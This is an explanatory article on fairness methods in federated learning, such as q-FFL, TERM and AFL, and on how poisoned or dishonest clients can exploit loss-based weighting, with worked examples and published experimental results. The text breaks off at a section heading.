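# Fairness in federated learning when some participants are malicious

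## How fair federated learning works and what it assumes about participants

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the result, but not the raw data, to a server, which combines the results into one global model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or similar devices, often many millions, and roughly 50 to 5,000 take part in each round of training. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually between 2 and 100, and most of them take part in every round. Google uses federated learning widely in its Gboard phone keyboard.

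A model trained in this way can work well for most clients and badly for a few. Researchers have proposed many methods to make performance more even across clients, or to share the benefits by some other rule. Most of these methods assume that every client follows the procedure and reports truthfully (the honest-client assumption). A malicious client deliberately violates this assumption. Fair methods give particular clients more influence based on what clients send, so a malicious client may be able to gain that influence for itself.

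### One round of training

Avent and colleagues divide a training round into five steps. The server first selects some of the currently eligible clients. Phones usually have to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi to be eligible. The selected clients download the current model, and each runs a training program on its own data. This program typically performs several steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower its error (the "loss"). The server then collects and combines the results, often leaving out clients that respond too late. Finally, it updates the global model and starts another round. Training a model for a phone application typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

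The standard rule for the combining step is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). If client $i$ holds $n_i$ training samples and sends back parameters $w_i$, the new global model is

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{n_i}{N}\, w_i, \qquad N = \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i ,$$

where $M$ is the number of clients in the round. A client may equally send only its update, meaning the change it made to the model or the gradient behind that change, and the server averages the updates with the same weights. The goal behind the rule, as Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023) write it in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, is to minimise the weighted sum of the clients' losses, $\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} F_i(w)$. A client with ten times the data counts ten times as much. The server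 cannot look at the data, so it has to take $n_i$ from the client.

### Why some clients get a worse model

Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter. Two large hospitals have 450 patients each, and their data fit best when the parameter is 0. A small hospital has 100 patients, and its data fit best at 10. Let each hospital's loss be the squared distance from its own best value. If each hospital trains to its own optimum and sends it back, FedAvg gives $0.45 \times 0 + 0.45 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$. Each large hospital then has a loss of 1, and the small one has a loss of 81.

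The gap arises even among honest participants because their data is heterogeneous (non-IID), meaning its distribution differs from client to client, and the averaging rule weights clients by size. Huang and colleagues distinguish two common forms of heterogeneity. In label skew, the mix of outcomes differs, as when hospitals specialise in different diseases. In domain skew, the same outcome looks different from place to place. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), who reviewed 121 papers in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, add that client selection can widen the gap before any averaging, since selection rules often favour fast devices with good connections and drop slow ones.

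One simple remedy is to give each hospital the same weight. The parameter then becomes 3.33, the small hospital's loss falls from 81 to 44.4, and the loss at each large hospital rises from 1 to 11.1. The average loss over all 1,000 patients rises from 9 to 14.4. Such corrections usually raise the average loss, and whether the increase is justified depends on what the hospitals owe one another.

Suppose the small hospital lies under plain FedAvg and claims 8,100 patients. Its weight becomes 0.9 and the parameter moves to 9. The small hospital now has a loss of 1 and the large ones have a loss of 81, an exact reversal. Even plain FedAvg relies on a patient count it doesn't verify, and methods built for fairness usually need much more information than that.

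### Three notions of fairness

Performance fairness means similar accuracy for all clients. It is a property of the finished model across participants, and Taik and colleagues found that researchers mostly judge it by variance: of two models, the fairer is the one whose accuracy varies less from client to client. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*. With $a_i$ for the accuracy at client $i$ and $\bar a$ for the mean over $n$ clients, it is

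$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \bar a)^2 .$$

If three clients' accuracies change from 90, 90 and 60 per cent to 70 per cent each, the variance falls from 200 squared percentage points to 0, but two clients lose 20 points and the third gains only 10. The variance is therefore of little use without the average. Some researchers prefer to raise the accuracy of the worst-off client, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

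When some clients are malicious, the formula also does not specify which clients' accuracy to include. An experimenter who planted the attackers can compute the variance over the honest clients alone, but a working server cannot, because it does not know which clients are honest.

Group fairness concerns people rather than clients. The question is whether the model treats groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, in similar ways. Write $A$ for the attribute (0 or 1), $Y$ for the true outcome and $\hat Y$ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value. The demographic parity gap compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction:

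$$\lvert r_0 - r_1 \rvert, \qquad \text{where } r_g = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = g) .$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people whose true outcome is favourable:

$$\left| P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1) \right| .$$

Suppose a lending model assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in each group would repay. In the first group, the model approves 40 of those who would repay and 5 of those who would not. In the second, it approves 45 who would repay and 20 who would not. The overall approval rates are 45 and 65 per cent, so the demographic parity gap is 0.20. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates are 80 and 90 per cent, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.10.

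Papers on fairness define the abbreviation EOD differently, so a reader cannot compare their EOD figures without checking the definitions. Mukhtiar and colleagues use it for "equal opportunity difference", the second measure above without the absolute value. Other papers use it for "equalized odds difference", which also covers people whose true outcome is unfavourable, and a common version reports the larger of the two gaps. In the lending example, the approval rates among those who would not repay are 10 and 40 per cent, so that version gives 0.30, while the equal opportunity difference is 0.10.

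Contribution fairness, also called collaborative fairness, means that clients receive rewards in proportion to what they add to the model. The reward may be money or a better copy of the model. Contribution fairness can contradict performance fairness. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that some researchers aim for equal final performance for every client, while others consider it unfair for a client with poor data to end up with the same accuracy as a client with good data.

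The usual principled measure of contribution is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. It is the average gain a client brings, taken over every order in which the clients could have joined:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $K$ is the set of all $n$ clients and $v(S)$ is the quality of a model trained by the clients in $S$. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent with no clients, 70 with client A alone, 60 with client B alone and 76 with both. A adds 20 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its value is 18. B's is 8, and together they account for the whole gain of 26. The number of subsets doubles with each extra client, so in practice researchers approximate.

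The designer must also choose what $v$ measures. Pejo (2026) observes in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that existing methods mostly use accuracy or loss. He instead scored clients by how much they improved the model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to manipulated inputs and its demographic parity. No client scored best on all three, and the scores were largely independent of one another. A bank that serves a minority population might add little to overall accuracy but a lot to group fairness, and a reward scheme based on accuracy would reward it too little.

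### What an attacker may control, and what it may want

| Under the attacker's control | What the attacker can do | What still works honestly |
|---|---|---|
| A client's training data | Insert, delete or alter samples | The training program, which now runs on bad data |
| Only the labels | Mark good borrowers as defaulters, say | The training program and the other features of each sample |
| The update | Send any parameters whatever | The other clients and the server |
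| Reported numbers | State a false sample count, loss, accuracy or fairness score | Possibly everything else, including the update |
| The server | Alter the global model or the combining rule, and read updates that nothing conceals | The clients |

Label poisoning, a form of data poisoning, means corrupting the labels in the training data. Model poisoning means sending an update altered to harm the global model. A client that may send anything is called Byzantine, a term from the study of faults in distributed computing. Avent and colleagues note that poisoned data always end up as a changed update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. They conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger but knew of no formal proof. Data poisoning still matters because far more people may be able to spoil the data on a device than to rewrite its software.

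Their list of attacks covers poisoned data, poisoned updates, and manipulated inputs to the finished model, but has no separate entry for false numbers sent alongside an update. This omission matters little under plain averaging, where the sample count is the only such number, but it matters more for a method that sets weights by loss or by a fairness score.

How often an attacker can act also depends on the setting. An attacker with one phone among hundreds of millions may take part in only one round, while a malicious bank in a group of ten can attack in every round and adapt. Attackers who control several clients can coordinate them, and because the server sends the model to every participant, they can usually inspect the model they are attacking. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues in which an attacker with 10 per cent of the devices planted a hidden behaviour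 in the global model even though the server was screening for anomalies.

Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by motive into four classes in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Untargeted attacks lower overall accuracy, and targeted attacks degrade performance on a particular task. Inference attacks extract facts about the training data, such as whether it included a given person's record, and reconstruction attacks try to recover the records themselves. An attacker can try to reconstruct a record from a single client's gradient by inventing a sample, computing the gradient it would produce, and adjusting the sample until the two gradients match.

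That scheme has no separate class for two other aims that directly affect fairness. One is to increase the model's bias against some group, which need not lower overall accuracy much. Raj P V and colleagues mention this aim, but as something a malicious server might do. The other is to get a reward without earning it, as a free rider does by contributing little or nothing and still collecting the finished model or the payment.

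### The standard protections

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The server may take the median of each parameter across clients, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum keeps the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. The proofs for these rules need assumptions that federated data often violate, and Avent and colleagues cite work by Fang and colleagues in which several of the rules did little against model poisoning. The rules also cannot always distinguish an unusual client from a malicious one. In the hospital example, the median of 0, 0 and 10 is 0, so the small hospital's honest contribution vanishes and its loss rises from 81 to 100.

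Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In the common design, clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. This prevents the server from extracting private data from any one client's update, but also from checking that update for poisoning.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation reveals little about any one person or client. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one entry and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

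$$P(\mathcal{M}(d) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{M}(d') \in S) + \delta .$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean strong privacy. Federated learning usually obtains the guarantee by clipping each update to a maximum length and adding random noise. Clipping also limits what one attacker can do in a round, which is why Avent and colleagues saw differential privacy as a possible foundation for defences against poisoned data. However, differential privacy reduces accuracy, and Taik and colleagues cite evidence that the reduction is larger for under-represented groups.

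### The argument about honest clients

Fair federated learning usually relies on clients to report who is badly served, because the server cannot see their data and rarely knows anyone's sex or race. For instance, q-FFL gives more weight to clients with high loss, but the clients report that loss themselves, so a client can gain weight by overstating it. Methods of this kind are therefore sound only if their clients are honest.

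The steps before the conclusion are hard to dispute, but the conclusion can mean two things. If "sound" means that the method's guarantee holds, the conclusion follows almost immediately, because a guarantee about true losses does not cover invented ones. If "sound" means that the method does more good than harm in use, the conclusion does not follow, because a cap on any client's weight might keep the damage small, the server might have its own data to check reports against, or malicious clients might be too rare to matter. FedAvg can also be poisoned, so an experiment that shows a fair method failing under attack proves little unless it also tests FedAvg under the same attack.

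Contribution fairness is a partial exception, since much of the work on it starts from the concern that some clients will cheat. Taik and colleagues argue that this confuses fairness with security, and that treating the detection of free riders as a fairness problem hides the harm to honest clients whose data are merely scarce or unusual. They also report that fewer than 10 per cent of the papers they reviewed tested their methods on data from the field of application. Most split a standard dataset among simulated clients. These clients run whatever code the experimenter gives them, so they are dishonest only if the experimenter makes them so.

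### How far researchers treat fairness, privacy and security apart

Avent and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most work studied robustness, privacy or fairness separately, and called understanding the three jointly an important open challenge. In 2023, Huang and colleagues described their survey as the first to study robustness, fairness and performance on heterogeneous data together. Of the roughly twenty earlier surveys in their comparison table, none is marked as covering both robustness and fairness.

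In *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also found that researchers had mostly studied the three topics separately. They write that the majority of methods that pursue fairness by changing the combining rule assume a simple setting without attacks, though they give no count. They conclude that a fairness algorithm alone will not be enough where privacy and security are also at stake.

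Their own tables show the separation was never complete. One lists seven works that address both security and fairness, though it lists no defence for two of them, which cover backdoor attacks and free riders. Another lists nine works on privacy and fairness. No work appears in both tables, which suggests that researchers were combining the three subjects only two at a time.

Newer fairness surveys pay only slightly more attention to attacks. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng, 2025) proposes eight directions for future research, of which two concern privacy and none concerns attacks, although it describes a system for industrial devices that detects poisoned models and another for drones that tolerates Byzantine participants. A 2026 survey by some of the same authors cuts the list to four: accuracy, privacy, generalisation and utility. It describes EAB-FL, an attack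 that deliberately increases bias, but lists it in a table of "fairness-oriented approaches" alongside methods meant to reduce bias.

Surveys of security have a matching gap in their coverage of fairness. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez and Falkouskaya, 2025) covers more than 200 papers and divides the methods into those that enhance security and those that preserve privacy, with no category for fairness. Raj P V and colleagues criticise earlier reviews for examining each type of adversary in isolation, and they discuss fairness mainly as something a malicious server could damage. Surveys are more reliable evidence of what surveyors emphasise than of what individual researchers are doing, since researchers may have published on a topic even if it is missing from a list of open problems.

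One recent study, *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026), covers all three subjects. It examines how combining privacy noise with a coordinate-wise median affects the detection of rare kinds of network attack, and reports a collapse in fairness. The study used one dataset and one robust rule, and gave every client data from the same distribution. It states that realistic, uneven data would probably make the collapse worse. It recommends developing rules for combining updates that can distinguish a minority client's noisy update from an attacker's, and testing defences against attackers who adapt to them.

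## Giving more weight to clients with high loss: q-FFL and TERM under poisoning

Many methods for performance fairness use a client's loss to measure how well the model serves that client. They give more weight to clients with high loss, so that training improves the model where it is worst. This makes sense when the high loss comes from scarce or unusual data, but corrupted labels also produce a high loss, and clients can overstate their losses.

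### The q-FFL objective

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, borrowed their approach from wireless networks, where an operator divides a scarce resource such as transmission time among users. Maximising total throughput can leave some users with very poor service, so network engineers use a family of objectives, called α-fairness, with one parameter that sets how much evenness matters. Li and colleagues treated the shared model as the scarce resource. Their objective, q-fair federated learning or q-FFL, is

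$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{q+1} \sum_k p_k\, F_k(w)^{q+1},$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ at client $k$, $p_k$ is a fixed weight (usually the client's share of all samples), and $q \ge 0$ sets the strength of the correction. At $q = 0$ this is the FedAvg objective.

The chain rule shows what the exponent does to each client's influence:

$$\nabla\!\left[\frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1}\right] = p_k\, F_k(w)^q\, \nabla F_k(w).$$

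q-FFL therefore multiplies each client's gradient by $F_k^q$. A client with twice the loss gets twice the multiplier at $q = 1$ and four times the multiplier at $q = 2$. The multipliers change each round with the losses, so a client loses its extra weight once the model performs well on its data.

### One round of q-FedAvg

FedAvg's local training steps cannot be used directly for q-FFL, because $F_k^{q+1}$ is not an average over individual samples. Li and colleagues therefore proposed q-FedAvg, a heuristic in which clients train on their ordinary loss and then apply the fairness multiplier.

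The server selects clients at random, with probabilities $p_k$, and sends them the current model $w^t$. Each client trains for a few passes over its data and arrives at its own model $\bar w_k$. It then computes

$$\Delta w_k = L\,(w^t - \bar w_k), \qquad \Delta_k = F_k(w^t)^q\, \Delta w_k,$$

$$h_k = q\,F_k(w^t)^{q-1}\,\lVert \Delta w_k \rVert^2 + L\,F_k(w^t)^q ,$$

and sends $\Delta_k$ and $h_k$ to the server. The server adds up both quantities over the selected clients and sets

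$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \frac{\sum_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k h_k}.$$

The constant $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, and in practice $1/L$ is the step size that worked best at $q = 0$. $h_k$ estimates the curvature of client $k$'s term in the objective. Dividing by the sum of the $h_k$ keeps the steps from being too large, so the step size doesn't need to be retuned for each $q$. At $q = 0$ every $h_k$ equals $L$, and the new global model is the average of the clients' models.

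The client computes both quantities it sends, and the server never sees the loss. The formula for $h_k$ gives some accidental protection because its first term grows with the square of the update's length. A client that inflates its update but computes $h_k$ honestly therefore mostly shortens the step for everyone. However, a client that has altered its software can report a small $h_k$ instead.

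### Agnostic federated learning and TERM

The most extreme version of this idea is older than q-FFL. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) pointed out in *Agnostic Federated Learning* that plain federated training assumes people will use the model in the same proportions as clients supplied the data. They imagined a large population of expensive phones, owned mostly by software engineers and other technical users, that supplies most of the training data for a model meant for everybody. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) instead prepares for the worst mixture of clients:

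$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures considered possible. If it includes every mixture, the worst one puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss, and the problem becomes $\min_w \max_k F_k(w)$.

Mohri and colleagues give an example with two clients and two outcomes. One client always sees outcome 1, and the other sees outcomes 0 and 1 equally often. A model trained on the pooled data gives outcome 1 a probability of 3/4, so the first client's loss is 0.29 and the second's is 0.84. Under AFL, the probability is 1/2 and both losses are 0.69. The gap in the pooled model comes from the objective, so more data would not close it.

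q-FFL approaches AFL as $q$ grows. Taking the $(q+1)$-th root of $\sum_k p_k F_k^{q+1}$ does not change which model minimises it, and as $q \to \infty$ the root tends to the largest $F_k$.

Tilted empirical risk minimisation, or TERM, uses an exponential where q-FFL uses a power. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* as a general method for weighting samples or groups. Applied to $m$ clients, its objective is

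$$\widetilde R(t; w) = \frac{1}{t} \log\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{t F_k(w)}\right),$$

and differentiating it gives client $k$ the weight

$$\frac{e^{tF_k(w)}}{\sum_j e^{tF_j(w)}} .$$

As the parameter $t$ approaches 0, TERM becomes the plain average of the clients' losses, and as $t$ goes to infinity it becomes the maximum, as in AFL. The relative weight of two clients depends on the ratio of their losses in q-FFL and on the difference in TERM. For a class of simple models, Li, Beirami and colleagues proved that raising $t$ never increases the variance of the losses or the largest loss, and never lowers the average loss.

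### Results with honest clients

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues presented q-FFL in 2020 and reported that it cut the variance of accuracy across clients by 45 per cent on average while overall accuracy stayed about the same. They compared $q = 0$ with a tuned value of $q$ in simulated federated networks on four datasets.

| Dataset | $q$ | Average accuracy (%) | Worst 10% of clients (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
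| Synthetic data | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 724 → 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 291 → 48 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare text | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 82 → 54 |

The vehicle data pulls up the average reduction in variance considerably. Variance fell by 84 per cent on that dataset and by 27 to 35 per cent on the other three. Even the smaller reductions are large given that average accuracy barely fell, and accuracy for the worst-served clients rose on every dataset.

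q-FFL also did slightly better than AFL at AFL's own task. On Adult, a census dataset that the experimenters split into people with and without a doctorate, the accuracy for the doctorate group was 69.9 per cent with plain training, 73.0 with AFL and up to 74.4 with q-FFL. However, none of these gains tells us how the method behaves when somebody cheats. As Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *FUSE*, the design of q-FedAvg does not allow for Byzantine clients.

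### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine are honest and have a loss of 0.5. The tenth has corrupted labels, and because the model's sensible predictions disagree with them, its loss is 2.5. Under q-FFL its share of the total weight is

$$\frac{2.5^q}{9 \times 0.5^q + 2.5^q} = \frac{5^q}{9 + 5^q}.$$

| Strength of the correction | Poisoned client's weight under q-FFL | Poisoned client's weight under TERM |
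|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 45% |
| 2 | 74% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.7% | more than 99.9% |

The first column gives $q$ for q-FFL and $t$ for TERM. The two scales are not equivalent, but the pattern is the same for both. At $q = 2$, one client in ten has almost three times the weight of the other nine together. On the vehicle data, $q = 5$ worked best. A client's effect on the model depends on the size and direction of its gradient as well as its weight.

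Suppose the poisoned client were instead an honest one whose data are hard to fit, such as a clinic with an old scanner that produces blurred images, and its loss were also 2.5. Every number in the table would stay the same, but the extra weight would now go to a client the method is meant to help. A rule that uses only the ten losses cannot treat the two cases differently. *FairMean* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the same conflict, noting that poor service and poisoned labels can both produce large losses.

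The conflict is easy to see in TERM because the same formula can serve either purpose. A positive $t$ raises the weight of high losses, while a negative $t$ lowers it. Li, Beirami and colleagues used negative values to deal with bad data. In one experiment they simulated 100 image labellers, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. With $t = -2$ and each labeller treated as a group, TERM matched the accuracy of a model trained without the bad labellers. A server could protect the ten-client network this way, but the clinic with the old scanner would lose nearly all of its influence.

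The same paper offers a partial solution that tilts in opposite directions at two levels. On a medical dataset with one rare class and 30 per cent of the labels shuffled, Li, Beirami and colleagues used a negative tilt on individual samples and a positive tilt on classes. Accuracy on the rare class was 77.8 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for ordinary training. This works because the method can give more weight to high-loss classes while giving less to high-loss samples, which may be mislabelled. In performance fairness, a high-loss client may need protection or may be malicious, and a single client-level tilt can't raise the weight of one kind while lowering the weight of the other. A negative tilt within each client could still help if only some of that client's labels were bad. Li, Beirami and colleagues tested random noise and left deliberate attacks to future work.

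### High losses and false reports of high losses

A malicious client can gain weight in two ways. It can train on bad labels, which gives it a genuinely high loss, or it can lie about its loss. The second is more dangerous, as the one-parameter model from the hospital example shows. Suppose that nine honest clients have data that fit best at 0, that the labels of a tenth client have been altered so that its data fit best at 10, and that each client's loss is the squared distance from its best value. Minimising the q-FFL objective gives

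$$9\,w^{2q+1} = (10 - w)^{2q+1}.$$

The parameter is 1 at $q = 0$, 3.25 at $q = 1$ and 3.92 at $q = 2$, and it approaches 5 as $q$ grows. Each honest client's loss is 1, 10.5 and 15.4 at these values of $q$, and it approaches 25. The damage is serious but bounded, because at the midpoint the poisoned client's loss is no higher than any other client's, so it gets no extra weight.

A client can remove the ceiling by reporting a false loss. Suppose the server uses AFL and the tenth client adds a constant $b$ to its loss. The server then minimises the larger of $w^2$ and $(10-w)^2 + b$, which are equal at $w = 5 + b/20$. With $b = 100$, $w$ reaches 10 and every honest client has a loss of 100. The result would be the same with nine thousand honest clients instead of nine, because AFL considers only the highest loss.

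Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020) noted in *FedMGDA+* that one client could take over AFL by adding a constant to its loss or multiplying the loss by one, and that q-FedAvg has the same problem, though less severely when $q$ is small. Adding a constant has no effect on FedAvg, because the gradient of a constant is zero, so this attack works only because of the fairness weighting. Multiplying the loss by $c$ multiplies the client's gradient by $c$ in FedAvg and by $c^{q+1}$ in q-FFL. At $q = 1$, exaggerating the loss tenfold therefore multiplies the gradient by 100, before any adjustment of the step size.

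Hu and colleagues tested both versions of the attack with a single attacker that took part in every round, which is realistic mainly in the cross-silo setting. On the Adult data, the client holding the records of people with doctorates added a constant to its loss. Without the attack, AFL and q-FedAvg did slightly better than FedMGDA+, but with it their accuracy fell almost to the level of a model trained on that client's data alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker multiplied its loss, and q-FedAvg was harmed more than any other method tested. FedMGDA+ withstood both attacks. It scales each client's gradient to the same length, sets weights from the gradients' directions, and does not use the size of the loss.

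One might object that a client able to falsify its loss could also falsify its update, and could wreck FedAvg that way. This is true, but under q-FFL the falsified update is harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues study a server that receives only the product $F_k^q \Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ now stands for the client's update before weighting. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$(\lambda F_k)^q\,(\lambda^{-q}\Delta_k) = F_k^q\,\Delta_k .$$

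At $q = 1$, for example, a client with a loss of 2 and an update of length 1 sends the same message as a client with a loss of 0.5 and an update of length 4 in the same direction. An unusually long update is a reason for suspicion under FedAvg, but under q-FFL it may be the intended effect of weighting by loss. Asking clients to report the loss separately would not solve this problem, since they could lie about that too, and it would reveal more about their private data to the server.

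Sun and colleagues also measured q-FFL's accuracy under seven attacks, with $q = 1$. Each round included ten honest clients and four attackers that could send anything. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without attackers was 77.0 per cent. It hardly changed when the attackers reversed the direction of their updates (76.5 per cent), but it fell to 43.5 per cent when they enlarged them and to about 14 per cent under three other attacks, close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. Under one attack, no run reached the end of training. These results show that q-FFL needs a defence against Byzantine clients, but the study did not test FedAvg under the same attacks, so they do not show whether fairness weighting made the damage worse.

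### Fair training and plain averaging under the same attacks

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Ditto*, using TERM as the fair method. The paper mainly proposes a remedy, giving each client its own model, but its tables also show how TERM and plain averaging perform under identical attacks. Its lead author had also led the work on q-FFL and TERM, so the comparison did not come from a rival group that might have picked a weak baseline.

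The experiment used two image datasets. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing in ten classes, which the researchers divided among 500 simulated clients so that each had five classes. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes from 205 clients, each of them a real writer. The model was a convolutional neural network, a standard type for images. The researchers made a random subset of clients malicious and gave them one of three attacks:

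- In label poisoning, the clients trained on labels chosen uniformly at random.
- In the random-update attack, they sent Gaussian noise with a mean of zero.
- In model replacement, they enlarged harmful updates so that these dominated the average.

Li, Hu and colleagues chose the number of rounds by running FedAvg on clean data, then used that number for every attack. They measured accuracy only on the honest clients. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with TERM at $t = 1$.

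| Attack and share of malicious clients | Fashion MNIST, plain averaging | Fashion MNIST, TERM | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 90.9 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| Label poisoning, 20% | 89.7 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 63.6 |
| Label poisoning, 50% | 85.5 | 63.7 | 72.7 | 56.2 |
| Label poisoning, 80% | 75.3 | 54.7 | 57.4 | 47.8 |
| Random updates, 20% | 90.0 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 44.0 |
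| Random updates, 50% | 88.2 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 33.6 |
| Model replacement, 10% | 75.3 | 65.3 | 51.7 | 35.3 |

Without attackers, plain averaging and TERM perform almost equally well. When 20 per cent of clients have random labels, plain averaging loses 1.4 points on Fashion MNIST and TERM loses 15.8. TERM does slightly worse on this dataset with 20 per cent of clients poisoned than plain averaging does with 80 per cent. The largest gap in the table, almost 37 points, is on FEMNIST when half of the clients send random updates. The gap is already 33 points when 20 per cent do. Zero-mean random noise partly cancels out when many clients count equally, and it probably cancels less when a few clients hold most of the weight.

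When some clients were poisoned, TERM gave the honest clients a worse model than plain averaging did, and the model's accuracy also varied more from client to client, which TERM is meant to reduce. On clean Fashion MNIST data, TERM reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across clients from 8 points to 7. With 20 per cent of clients poisoned, the standard deviation was 12 points under TERM and 8 under plain averaging.

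Li, Hu and colleagues ran the same attacks on a dataset of vehicle sensors with 23 clients and a simple linear model. Across the three datasets, TERM did worse than plain averaging in 23 of 27 attacked settings. In the four exceptions, plain averaging had already fallen to about 61 per cent or lower. When every client was honest, fair training helped more on the vehicle data than on the other two datasets, with TERM halving the standard deviation from 16 points to 8.

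### Why a higher setting of t did more damage

Li, Hu and colleagues also varied TERM's fairness parameter, using $t = 1$, 2 and 5 under label poisoning. Accuracy on honest clients fell as $t$ rose. They concluded that the model was overfitting to the corrupted clients, which TERM's weighting explains. With ten classes and random labels, a model that doesn't memorise individual samples can do no better than give each class a probability of one tenth, for a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. An untrained model has roughly this loss on every client's data, so all clients start with similar weights. As training proceeds, the honest clients' losses fall and the poisoned clients' losses do not. Because TERM gives more weight to clients with higher loss, every improvement for honest clients shifts more weight to the poisoned ones.

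Suppose two clients in ten have random labels and a loss of 2.3, and the other eight have a loss of 0.5. The two poisoned clients hold 60 per cent of the weight at $t = 1$, 90 per cent at $t = 2$ and more than 99.9 per cent at $t = 5$. The model has nothing useful to learn from random labels, so the poisoned clients' loss stays high and they keep the weight. If the labels were altered in a consistent way instead, the model could learn to fit them, and the extra weight would shrink as the loss fell.

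A lower $t$ would limit the damage. At $t = 0.1$, the lowest value Li, Beirami and colleagues tried when tuning TERM for fairness, the two poisoned clients would hold 23 per cent of the weight, only slightly more than under equal weighting. But an honest client with a loss of 2.3 would get only 1.2 times the weight of a client with a loss of 0.5, which would not help it much. The result for TERM at $t = 1$ does not extend to every method that favours high losses, since Zheng and colleagues later found that q-FFL can still beat FedAvg under label poisoning.

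## Screening or capping high-loss clients: H-nobs and FairMean

Neither q-FFL nor TERM protects the server against malicious clients. The obvious fix is to keep the fair objective and replace the server's average with a robust aggregation rule. Clients would still weight their gradients by loss, and the server would remove suspicious gradients before combining the rest. H-nobs (2023) does this by discarding the gradients with the largest norms. FairMean (September 2026) keeps the average and limits how much extra weight a client can gain from a high loss.

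### Why screening removes badly served clients

In the earlier example, nine clients have a loss of 0.5 and the tenth has a loss of 2.5. If their unweighted gradients are equally long, the q-FFL weighting of Li and colleagues makes the tenth client's gradient five times as long as the others at $q = 1$ and 25 times as long at $q = 2$. A server that discards the longest gradient in each round will remove this client. That is the right decision if the client's labels are corrupted, but if it is the honest clinic with the old scanner, it loses all of the 10 per cent influence it would have had under plain averaging.

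Robust rules have trouble with unusual clients even without fairness weighting. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and several similar rules rely heavily on honest clients having similar data. When the data differ, honest gradients spread out, which according to *ProDiGy* (2025) makes malicious updates increasingly hard to distinguish from honest ones. Performance fairness also matters most when clients' data differ, so fair methods tend to need protection in the conditions where the standard rules are weakest.

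### The H-nobs algorithm

*H-nobs* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this conflict with norm-based screening, a robust rule whose guarantee doesn't require clients to have similar data. The rule ranks gradients by length (their norm) and ignores their direction. The server's one setting is the share $\beta$ of gradients to discard, which must be at least the share $\alpha$ of malicious clients.

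In each round of H-nobs, every honest client sends the gradient of its own fair objective, which for q-FFL is $F_i^q \nabla F_i$, and malicious clients may send anything. The server discards the longest $\beta m$ of the $m$ gradients and updates the model with the average of the rest. H-nobs works with any fair objective that is a sum of separate terms, one for each client.

The server discards enormous gradients, so an attacker can no longer dominate the average by sending one. To have any influence, the attacker must send a gradient small enough for the server to keep.

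### How far an attacker can push the average

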